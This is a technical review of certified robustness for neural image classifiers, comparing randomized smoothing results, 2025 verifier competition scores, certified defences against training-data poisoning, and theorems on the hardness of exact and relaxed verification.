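Deterministic proofs scale poorly to large models, so most certificates for large image classifiers come from randomized smoothing. The table combines results from two groups. Sun and colleagues tested denoised smoothing and their own method, which chooses a noise level for each image. Lin and colleagues tested standard smoothing and a version that smooths an ensemble of networks. All radii are l2 distances, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. Clean accuracy here means certified accuracy at radius zero, so an abstention counts as an error.

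| Test set and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Ensemble, σ = 0.5 | 68.8% | 48.4% | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Noise chosen per image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Standard smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 63.4% | 41.4% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Ensemble, σ = 0.5 | 68.8% | 29.5% | 9.2 |
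| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 28.6% | 14.1 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Noise chosen per image | 74.0% | 48.0% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Ensemble, σ = 0.5 | 61.2% | 39.6% | 120.3 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Standard smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 56.5% | 34.6% | 123.5 |

The times are only roughly comparable because Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image on a consumer graphics card, while Lin and colleagues used 100,000 on a data-centre card.

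Denoised smoothing with diffusion models, a method from 2023, still has the highest clean accuracy on both test sets. It also has the highest certified accuracy in three of the four possible comparisons at these radii, including 64.4% on ImageNet at 0.5. In the fourth, CIFAR-10 at 1.0, the ensemble is ahead by about one percentage point. Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. At a radius of 2.0, no method that Sun and colleagues tested certified more than 7% of CIFAR-10 or about 25% of ImageNet.

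These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly across an image's 3,072 numbers moves each one by about 2.3 brightness levels. A typical ImageNet classifier takes 150,528 numbers as input, so an even change of length 1.0 moves each one by only two thirds of a level.

The CIFAR-10 figure also converts to the l-infinity norm, which most verifiers use. Changing each number in an image by at most 2/255 moves the image an l2 distance of at most 0.43, so a certificate at 0.5 covers all such changes. Denoised smoothing therefore certifies at least 57.0% of CIFAR-10 against them.

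Sun and colleagues compare their per-image method mainly with Multiscale, an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their method certified 45.3% of images and Multiscale certified 39.2%. They report this difference of about six percentage points as a 15.6% improvement, which is relative to Multiscale's result.

With a single noise level, σ = 0.5, denoised smoothing certified 49.5% of CIFAR-10 at the same radius without any fine-tuning, more than the per-image method. It was also ahead at 0.75 and 1.25, and on ImageNet at every listed radius up to 1.5. But with 10,000 copies, this noise level cannot certify any radius above about 1.6, so its score at 2.0 is zero, compared with 17.0% for the per-image method. On these figures, a defender who knows the relevant radius in advance would do better to pick one noise level to suit it. Choosing noise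 per image helps a defender who wants some protection at both small and large radii.

### Scores that lack a comparable proof

Lin and colleagues report much higher scores for their own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, than any in the table, including 81.1% at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, in 0.7 seconds per image, with a network trained without noise. The method replaces the network's votes on noisy images with samples from an approximation, and its confidence bound applies only to that approximation.

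Lin and colleagues' theorem about the approximation error doesn't close the gap. Their method first treats the network as linear near the clean image, which gives a Gaussian distribution for the scores. It then replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a standard one, the Dirichlet distribution. The theorem bounds only the error from this second step. It also assumes that the scores vary little, includes a constant of unknown size, and isn't used to calculate the radius.

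Their own experiments show how large the error can be. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the correct label to win about 84% of the vote. For networks trained without noise, the approximation puts the correct label above that level on 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images, but standard smoothing, which samples the real votes, certifies only 0.8%. Chance can't explain the difference, since 100,000 copies determine a vote share to within about half a percentage point. At radius zero, the approximation gives 85.4% and sampling gives 8.4%.

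The smoothing theorem doesn't certify the approximate classifier, because it applies to actual averages over noise. Certifying that classifier instead of the vote would require a separate proof that its answer stays the same when an attacker moves the input. The 81.1% is therefore an estimate that direct sampling contradicts, and it doesn't belong in a ranking of certified accuracies. Lin and colleagues similarly object that Accelerated Smoothing, an earlier shortcut that trains a second model to predict the vote counts, lacks formal guarantees.

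Hong and colleagues give each pixel its own noise level. In Lin and colleagues' listing for CIFAR-10, this method drops only from 78.4% at a radius of 0.5 to 74.0% at 1.0, while standard smoothing drops from 41.4% to 21.8%. The noise pattern can be fixed, learned for the whole dataset, or generated for each image by a small network. The first two versions give ordinary certificates. The third needs caution because it holds the clean image's noise pattern fixed under attack, which a deployed system could not do.

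This matters because the generator can also shift the average of the noise, which in effect adds a fixed picture to the input without changing the certified radius. In principle, a generator could recognize the clean image and add a picture that reveals its label. The proof assumes that the added picture stays the same under attack, so almost no attack it considers would change the vote. In a deployed system, however, the generator would receive the attacked image and might add the picture for the wrong label. If the per-image version produced the scores that Lin and colleagues list, those scores measure a different property from the ones in the table.

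### The 2025 verifier competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, compares deterministic verifiers each year. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025 and seven remained for the final evaluation. The organizers ran every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consisted of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A benchmark was a set of related instances with a total time limit of six hours.

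A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, earned nothing for answering "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then received a score of 100, and the others received scores in proportion to their points. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counted as much as one with 1,080. The 16 benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track.

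The organizers usually did not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagreed, the tool reporting a violation had to produce a working counterexample. A false "proved" could therefore earn 10 points if no other tool produced such a counterexample.

Rounding complicated even this check, because some counterexamples worked on one machine and narrowly failed on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the regular track twice, once with exact replay and once with a tolerance of one millionth:

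| Tool | Score, exact replay | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 437 |

The scores computed with the tolerance are more credible. Under exact replay, NNV got credit for proving 190 of the 200 instances in a benchmark based on CIFAR-100, and α,β-CROWN got credit for refuting 29 of them, so at least 19 properties counted as both true and false. With the tolerance, the organizers marked 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and NNV fell from first place on that benchmark to last.

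A "proved" answer in the competition is not always backed by a proof. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and reports that a property holds if it finds none, answers its developers describe as "high-confidence but unsound".

α,β-CROWN's 1600 is the maximum, so with the tolerance it matched or beat every other tool on all 16 regular benchmarks. A total score can still hide differences between tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading verifiers tend to complement one another. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum solved many instances that a rival called PeregriNN could not, and the reverse was also true. Someone with a single network to verify may have good reason to try several tools.

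Grouping all 25 benchmarks by network type shows which types remain difficult to verify. The table gives the share of instances that the first- and third-placed tools solved, by either proving or disproving the property, under the scoring with the tolerance. An instance counts as unsolved if a tool has no result for it.

| Network type | Benchmarks | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
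| Fully connected | 7 | 1,662 | 98% | 89% |
| Convolutional and residual | 10 | 1,117 | 86% | 55% |
| More complex designs | 8 | 669 | 88% | 43% |

One benchmark of small sentence classifiers accounts for nearly two thirds of the fully connected instances. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share in that row would be 95%. The more complex designs include vision transformers and networks with trigonometric functions. Excluding the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN settled 99% of that group's instances.

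Verifiers now routinely solve some older problems. The ACAS Xu benchmark checks 186 properties of small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

A verifier can solve an instance by proving the network robust or by finding a counterexample, so a high solve count does not establish robustness. On a benchmark of road-sign classifiers whose weights or activations take only two values, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples. The instances allowed every pixel to change by between 1 and 15 brightness levels.

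The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a similar arrangement, in which the organizers ran all the tools on Amazon's cloud with their developers' settings. All scores and shares given here are from 2025, so they may understate what verifiers can now do.

### Network size and difficulty

Two benchmarks in the extended track show that a network's size can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to verify. One contains two vision transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The other uses VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG16 instances but only 125 of the 200 transformer instances.

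The VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel can change, most neurons in the early layers keep their exact values and many later ones stay on the same side of zero, so the verifier has few unstable neurons to split. Verifying a large network against changes to one pixel can therefore be much easier than verifying a small network against changes to every pixel. The total of 18 includes both extremes, so it doesn't show that verifiers can handle large ImageNet classifiers under ordinary norm-ball attacks.

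In the transformer instances, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 1/255, or one brightness level. Because attention layers are hard to bound, the two networks have only two or three layers and replace one standard type of layer with one that is easier to verify. They classify only 59.8% and 62.2% of clean images correctly.

The designers also removed the easy cases, discarding images for which an attack with 1,000 random restarts found an adversarial example and images that a basic linear-bound method could certify. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network and allowed 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN's 62.5% is therefore a success rate on these harder images, and the networks' certified accuracy over the whole test set could be higher or lower.

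Smoothing works on much larger models. The classifier in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments is also a vision transformer, but it has 87 million parameters, over a thousand times as many. Their per-image method certified 57.5% of the test set at an l2 radius of 0.25, which covers every l-infinity change of up to 1/255.

### The gap between proofs and attacks

The competition's results also show how far apart proofs and attacks can remain on the same network. These are α,β-CROWN's results on four benchmarks:

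| Benchmark | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Share for which the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 131 | 19 | 0 | 87.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 137 | 38 | 25 | 68.5% to 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 50.0% to 85.5% |
| Vision transformers | 125 | 0 | 75 | 62.5% to 100% |

The TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and come from certified training with CROWN's linear bounds. Even so, more than a third of the CIFAR-100 instances remained undecided after 100 seconds each. The benchmark's designers had removed images that CROWN alone could certify, so the undecided share of the full test set would be smaller.

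The ReluSplitter benchmark shows that a verifier can leave an instance undecided for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. It contains both original networks and versions rewritten to have more unstable neurons. The rewritten versions compute the same function as the originals, so they are equally robust. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the benchmark's 220 instances, and PyRAT settled 77.

With smoothing, part of the gap can come from the number of samples. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, denoised smoothing certified 35.3% of images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0, because the method cannot certify a radius above 0.8 from 10,000 noisy copies of an image at this noise level. Many of the images may still be robust at 1.0.

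For the same classifier at a radius of 0.5, robust accuracy lies between the certified 57.0% and roughly the clean accuracy of 86.6%. Attacking the vote could lower the upper figure, but it would take a lot of computation because each step may need many noisy copies of the input.

People often compare the best certified accuracy in the literature with the best accuracy under attack at the same radius. These figures usually come from different networks, one trained for certification and the other trained adversarially. In that case, the gap combines the robustness that the proof misses on the first network with the accuracy its designers gave up to make it provable. A better verifier could reduce the first part but not the second. The comparison also doesn't show that the uncertified network is safer, because that network's score depends on which attacks people have tried.

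### Chosen instances, clean images and shifted data

Benchmark designers choose which networks, images and sizes of change to include, and the share of instances solved depends heavily on those choices. MetaRoom, for example, tests whether an object classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves slightly. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than those a robot's camera would make in normal use.

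The teams that build the verifiers also propose many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed several, including the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks and one on controller stability for which theirs was the only tool with a score. Teams have good reason to propose problems near the limit of what their own tool can do, and other teams can vote to keep a benchmark out of the regular track. But a tool's total score still partly reflects which problems its developers and rivals thought worth including.

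Certified accuracy has a different limitation. Researchers compute it on clean test images with known labels, and a deployed system has neither.

The scores also apply only to data like the test set. A certificate for a single photograph is valid wherever the photograph comes from, but the share of photographs that get a correct, certified label can change with the source. The road-sign benchmark's designers trained their networks on German signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs, keeping only the types that appear in the German data. The most accurate network classified 96.5% of the German signs correctly, 88.2% of the Belgian ones and 81.5% of the Chinese ones. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so that network's certified accuracy on the Chinese signs is at most 81.5% at any radius. The competition drew all 45 of its instances from the German test set.

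A verifier can check robustness to a shift in the data if someone describes the shift mathematically. In one competition benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the property requires the classifier to label all of them correctly. Three tools settled all 72 instances. The proofs cover the slanted digits that the second network can generate, so their value for real handwriting depends on how well that network imitates it.

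## Measured poisoning robustness: how many bad examples are tolerated

Researchers report certified robustness to poisoning either as certified accuracy at a given number of corrupted training examples or as the median number of corrupted examples tolerated per test input. Most experiments use MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training), CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images), or GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes).

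### Partition voting and its successors

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions of training examples, which is 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 the number was 9, or 0.018%. Replacing an example counts as two changes, so the guarantees cover only about 250 replacements on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10.

A model can learn more from a small part of MNIST than from a small part of CIFAR-10. A vote among k models can be certified against at most k/2 changes to the training set, so the MNIST result needs more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 60 images, or about six of each digit. Splitting CIFAR-10 among 1,000 models would give each model five images per class, and it is much harder to learn to recognize a bird or a truck from five small photographs. Adding models raises the maximum number of changes that can be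 certified, but Levine and Feizi found that it also lowers the accuracy of both the individual models and the vote.

Later methods derive modestly stronger guarantees from the votes. The method of Wang and colleagues, which uses overlapping training sets, certified up to 3 or 4 percentage points more of the test images than partition voting at the same settings. Its individual models were about as accurate as those in partition voting, but the defender has to train many more of them.

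Rezaei and colleagues, who added the run-off round, also tried a simpler way to use extra training. They kept the partitions separate and trained several models on each with different random seeds, so each voter became a small ensemble. This makes the voters more accurate, while a bad example still reaches at most one of them. More accurate voters also help bagging. Jia and colleagues raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with transfer learning, starting each model from one already trained on other data. The certificate then depends on that other data being clean.

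### Counting the flips each model can withstand

Partition voting assumes that a single bad example can change a model's vote, which is pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for attackers who can change only labels. Its method, EnsembleCert, computes how many labels an attacker would have to change to switch each model's vote to each other class. It then finds the set of switches that changes the ensemble's result and requires the fewest label changes in total.

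Suppose 10 models vote 8 to 2 for label A, A wins ties, and each model that chose A needs 40 changed labels to switch. The attacker has to switch four models to change the result. The ordinary certificate guarantees the result against up to three changed labels, while EnsembleCert guarantees it against up to 159.

It is difficult to find how many bad examples each model tolerates. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler method that compares the test input with every training example. With one choice of loss and strong enough regularization, each training label contributes to the score in proportion to the similarity between its example and the test input. With two classes, changing a label reverses its contribution, so the best attack changes the labels with the largest contributions first. If the score is 10 and the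 largest contributions are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.8, changing these labels in turn lowers the score to 6, 3, 1 and −0.6, so the prediction withstands at most three changes.

With a second loss, which leads to kernel regression, an ensemble of 10 models on CIFAR-10 had a median certificate of 219 changed labels, and an ensemble of 1,000 had 173. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. Using more models makes the partitions smaller, so each model depends on fewer labels. Eventually, one changed label is enough to change a model's prediction, and EnsembleCert has no advantage over the ordinary count.

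Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees do not require very large ensembles. Their results support this for heavily regularized models, in which no single label matters much, but with weak regularization, more partitions improved the median. Levine and Feizi also have a better result for MNIST than 356. For half of all test images, their certificates cover more than 500 insertions or deletions, and also more than 500 changed labels, because a relabelled image stays in its partition. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate their medians over correctly classified images only.

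On CIFAR-10, however, a single model was certified against more changed labels than a large ensemble. Without partitioning the training set, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some test images against 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the set. Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500, which is also the most that a vote among 1,000 models can cover. On MNIST restricted to the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy close to 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

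These certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks. For a network of width w, the scores differ from the infinite case by an amount on the order of ln w/√w, with high probability, but the constant is unknown. A defender could avoid this problem by deploying the equivalent similarity-based classifier. For CIFAR-10, the wide network has one hidden layer and no activation function, so the equivalent classifier is a simple model applied to features that another network had already learned from unlabelled images. The strong regularization also reduces clean accuracy somewhat. Kernel regression also requires a matrix comparing every pair of training examples, which would have 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran it without partitions only on the digits 1 and 7.

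### Bagging with noise

Rose and Oprea tested their combination of bagging and noise with 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. Their 99.9% confidence applies to all certificates for a test set together. With 10,000 MNIST test images and ten classes, each confidence bound may therefore have at most a one in 100 million chance of failing.

The newer method's main result concerns backdoor attacks on the digits 1 and 7. The attacker may change each corrupted training image, and the test image, by an l2 distance of up to 1, which is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. With 260 of the 13,007 training images (2%) corrupted, certified accuracy was still over 45%. RAB, the earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set, had no useful certified accuracy beyond 65 corrupted images (0.5%). A typical model in the newer method trains on a bag of 100 examples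 that includes only two of the 260 corrupted images, while every model in RAB trains on all 260.

The 45% figure measures how much of a working classifier's accuracy the proof can still guarantee. It would be poor as an ordinary accuracy, because a rule that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would score about 50% with any amount of poisoning.

In *RAB* (2020), Weber and colleagues report 72.6% certified accuracy on an MNIST task at a radius of 2.0, which covers only a few corrupted images unless the change to each is small. The radius limits the combined change to the whole dataset. If each corrupted image moves by a distance of 1, the radius allows four images, since √4 = 2, or three if the test image changes as well. If each moves by only 0.1, it allows 400. The attack in the same experiment corrupted 10% of the training data with changes of length 1, far more than the certificate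 covers.

Bagging also takes less computation than RAB in these experiments. In the full MNIST backdoor test, Rose and Oprea trained each bagged model for 200 passes over 300 examples, and each RAB model for 20 passes over all 60,000. With 10,000 models per method, that comes to 600 million training examples for bagging and 12 billion for RAB, counting repeats.

Limiting the size of each corruption helps only when the limit is very small. On MNIST, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and bags of 100, Rose and Oprea certified substantially more poisoning when each corrupted image could move by at most 1. At a limit of 2, the certificate was almost the same as with no limit. Moving an image by 2 is equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white, or changing every pixel by about 18 brightness levels. Real poisoned images could easily differ from the originals by more than that.

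Without a useful limit on size, the bag size sets a ceiling. Plain bagging can certify a replacement attack only if more than half of the bags are clean, even when all the models agree:

| Training set | Bag size | Most replacements that plain bagging can cover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 414 | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 172 | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 34 | 0.07% |

Rose and Oprea used bags of 200 or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, depending on the experiment. With bags of 200, each model learns from about 20 images per class.

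Label noise helped only on two-class tasks. On the digits 1 and 7, heavy noise on both features and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set, or 455 images, against an attacker who could change labels and make small changes to features. Plain bagging with the same bag size of 30 could certify at most about 2.3%. With ten classes, label noise gave no improvement over plain bagging. Label noise does more harm than feature noise because a wrong label removes the only information about an image's class, while an image that loses some detail can still be recognizable.

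The type of noise made less difference. For l1 attacks, uniform noise was competitive with Gaussian noise up to about 1.2% poisoning, and Laplace noise was slightly better from 1.5%. Under the other norms, Gaussian noise was the best of the three. Plain bagging always had the highest accuracy without an attack.

### Single training runs

Methods that follow one training run avoid having to train an ensemble. Sosnin and colleagues report that Abstract Gradient Training with interval bounds typically adds less than twice the ordinary training time. Keeping the bounds narrow enough to prove anything is difficult. They found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes over the data, and that the bounds are weaker for the usual loss with many classes than for two-class tasks or regression. Large batches help because they dilute the attack. Five bad examples make up a quarter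 of a batch of 20 but only 0.05% of a batch of 10,000.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that Abstract Gradient Training has been tested only on small fully connected networks and that its bounds can become useless within a few training steps. On CIFAR-10, their own method certified significantly more images against changed labels.

Sosnin and colleagues tested their exact mixed-integer method on single-layer linear models and three small datasets, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per problem. On Halfmoons, an artificial two-class dataset with 100 training points and 40 test points, the solver proved that it had found the worst possible attack for up to five changed labels. For six or more, it ran out of time and returned only a bound.

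The number of possible attacks grows quickly, from about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 to 75 million ways to choose five. A linear model trains fast enough that the program can retrain it on every possibility for up to about four changes.

On a diabetes dataset with 320 training examples, the exact method found an attack that kept training from converging and made the loss oscillate. The attacker could change 50 of the labels (16%) by up to 0.5 each. On all three datasets, earlier incomplete methods such as Abstract Gradient Training certified an accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those used to test the earlier methods. For now, the exact method is therefore most useful for measuring how much the looser methods miss.

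Taheri and colleagues applied barrier certificates to the larger image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). They report radii above zero on all three, but each radius holds only with a stated confidence and for training runs like those sampled. The radii can't be converted to a number of bad examples, because they limit the size of each change rather than the number of images changed.

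### The results on one scale

The table converts the main results to counts and shares of the training set.

| Training set | Method | Models | The attacker may | Examples | Share | What withstands the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Partition voting | Over 1,000 | Insert or delete | Over 500 | 0.83% | Half of test images |
| CIFAR-10 | Partition voting | At least 18 | Insert or delete | 9 | 0.018% | Half of test images |
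| MNIST | EnsembleCert | 12 | Change labels | 356 | 0.59% | Half of correctly classified images |
| CIFAR-10 | EnsembleCert | 10 | Change labels | 219 | 0.44% | Half of correctly classified images |
| CIFAR-10 | One infinitely wide network | 1 | Change labels | 1,000 | 2% | Some test images |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | Bagging with noise | 10,000 | Alter training and test images by up to 1 | 260 | 2% | Over 45% of test images |
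| Halfmoons | Exact method | 1 | Change labels | 5 | 5% | Exact worst-case accuracy |

Comparing shares can be misleading when the datasets differ in size. The exact method tolerates the highest share of bad examples in the table but the smallest number. For an attacker who has to create accounts or upload files, the number is usually a better measure of the effort required.

The two 2% results assume different attackers. One can relabel a thousand images but cannot change their pixels, and the other can alter pixels only slightly but can also add a trigger to the test image. Neither certificate covers the other attack. The CIFAR-10 results against changed labels also rely on features learned from the unlabelled training images. An attacker who could insert images might corrupt those features, and the certificates would no longer apply.

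The partition-voting results also do not automatically extend to backdoors, because they hold the test input fixed. *PECAN* (2023) introduces a deterministic defence against backdoors and reports successful backdoor attacks on systems certified only against poisoning or only against evasion. The certificate for nine changes is the only CIFAR-10 entry in the table that allows an attacker to insert arbitrary images.

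## Theorems on what cannot be certified

Better algorithms and faster computers will close some of the gap between proofs and attacks, but several theorems establish limits that will remain. Each theorem relies on assumptions, and a defender can sometimes avoid its limit by choosing a method or model that does not satisfy them.

### The cost of exact answers

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that finding a permitted input that gives a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. For a classifier, such an input is an adversarial example. Most computer scientists expect that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

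The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate this clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 0 when a = b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 in the other seven cases. A final neuron adds the results for all the clauses. Its output can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

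A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and a = b = 0.5 would satisfy the clause even though neither a nor b is true. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to exclude such values, but 0.5 still passes. For each input x, the neurons compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and the result must lie between 0 and ε. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, which is allowed. Requiring exactly ε leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this and another flaw in the proof, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because a verifier can then try every on/off pattern and solve a linear program for each.

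Certifying an input means proving that no adversarial example exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states that this problem is coNP-complete, even for networks four neurons wide. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network isn't robust, since anyone can check it by running the network once. But unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect, the shortest proofs of some true robustness claims grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

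Researchers have looked for restrictions that would make exact verification easy, such as limiting the number of inputs. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, and a verifier can check these regions one by one. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer, there are up to roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has up to about a million regions for three inputs and 10²⁰ for ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The paper also extends earlier proofs that a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute. Designers of Lipschitz certificates avoid that problem by building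 networks with a known bound on the constant.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can remain hard when a little random noise is added to every weight, so the hardness does not depend on delicately balanced weights. The proof encodes a formula with m clauses in a network whose largest output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together. It uses formulas in which either all the clauses or at most 90% of them can be satisfied together, and telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The largest output is then either m/3 or at most 0.3m, a gap that grows with m. Noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 on every weight has a total effect that also grows with m, but more slowly than the gap, and it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average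 over such noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

Verification gets harder still if the weights are uncertain as well as the input. A network without activation functions is easy to verify when its weights are fixed, because it computes a linear function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that if the weights may vary within even very tight tolerances, verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP. The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights together, as in the exact poisoning certificates.

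All these theorems describe worst cases. They rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and α,β-CROWN solves many competition instances within minutes. Designers can also make verification easier by training networks to have few unstable neurons.

### Limits on relaxations

Incomplete verifiers are fast because they replace each activation function with a simpler set, such as the triangle around a ReLU. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that all methods that enclose each activation function separately in a convex set share a limit. These methods include interval bounds and CROWN. For the ReLU, the triangle is the smallest such set, so none of them can give a tighter bound than a linear program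 that uses all the triangles at once. Salman and colleagues proved that, for common activation functions, the same limit applies to verifiers that solve a dual problem, which penalizes constraint violations.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" reports experiments that used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the limit on how tight layer-wise convex relaxations can be for real networks. One test used a small digit classifier with adversarial training and an l-infinity radius of 0.1. A fast method could show only that the error under attack was at most 71%, and the best possible relaxation of this kind lowered the bound to 62%. An exact solver lowered it to 34% before running out of time. For a network of the same design trained with a relaxation, the best relaxation gave 17.2% and the exact answer was 14.5%. The limit therefore matters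 most for networks that were not trained for certification.

The function max(x1, x2) shows where the precision goes. A network can compute it as x2 + h, where h = ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest output is 1. The input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle gives h ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5, and the bound on the output is

x2 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

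The triangle only uses the difference x1 − x2. A method that uses both inputs can derive h ≤ 1 − x2, because x1 is at most 1, and this gives the exact bound of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) builds two polynomial-time verification algorithms on this idea. They still treat one neuron at a time, but their relaxation accounts for all of that neuron's inputs, which makes it much tighter than the triangle.

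Other verifiers relax several neurons jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that this doesn't remove the barrier. In their example, the first layer of a network turns a square of inputs into pairs (u1, u2) that fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

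|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

The smallest value this takes on the real pairs is 1, but any convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. If the score is this value minus 0.5, it never falls below 0.5, yet no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can prove it is positive. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

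A relaxation that covers several layers at once can avoid this failure, but Mao and colleagues showed that adding enough layers that only copy their input brings it back. A method that jointly relaxes 99% of a network's layers still fails on some networks. They formalized all their proofs in Lean.

One way around this limit is to rewrite the network without changing the function it computes. Mao and colleagues proved that a version with exact bounds always exists, but their construction requires already knowing the exact bounds, so it doesn't help find them. The other way is to split the problem into cases, as branch and bound does. Mao and colleagues also proved that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one and sometimes needs exponentially fewer, although each case takes more computation.

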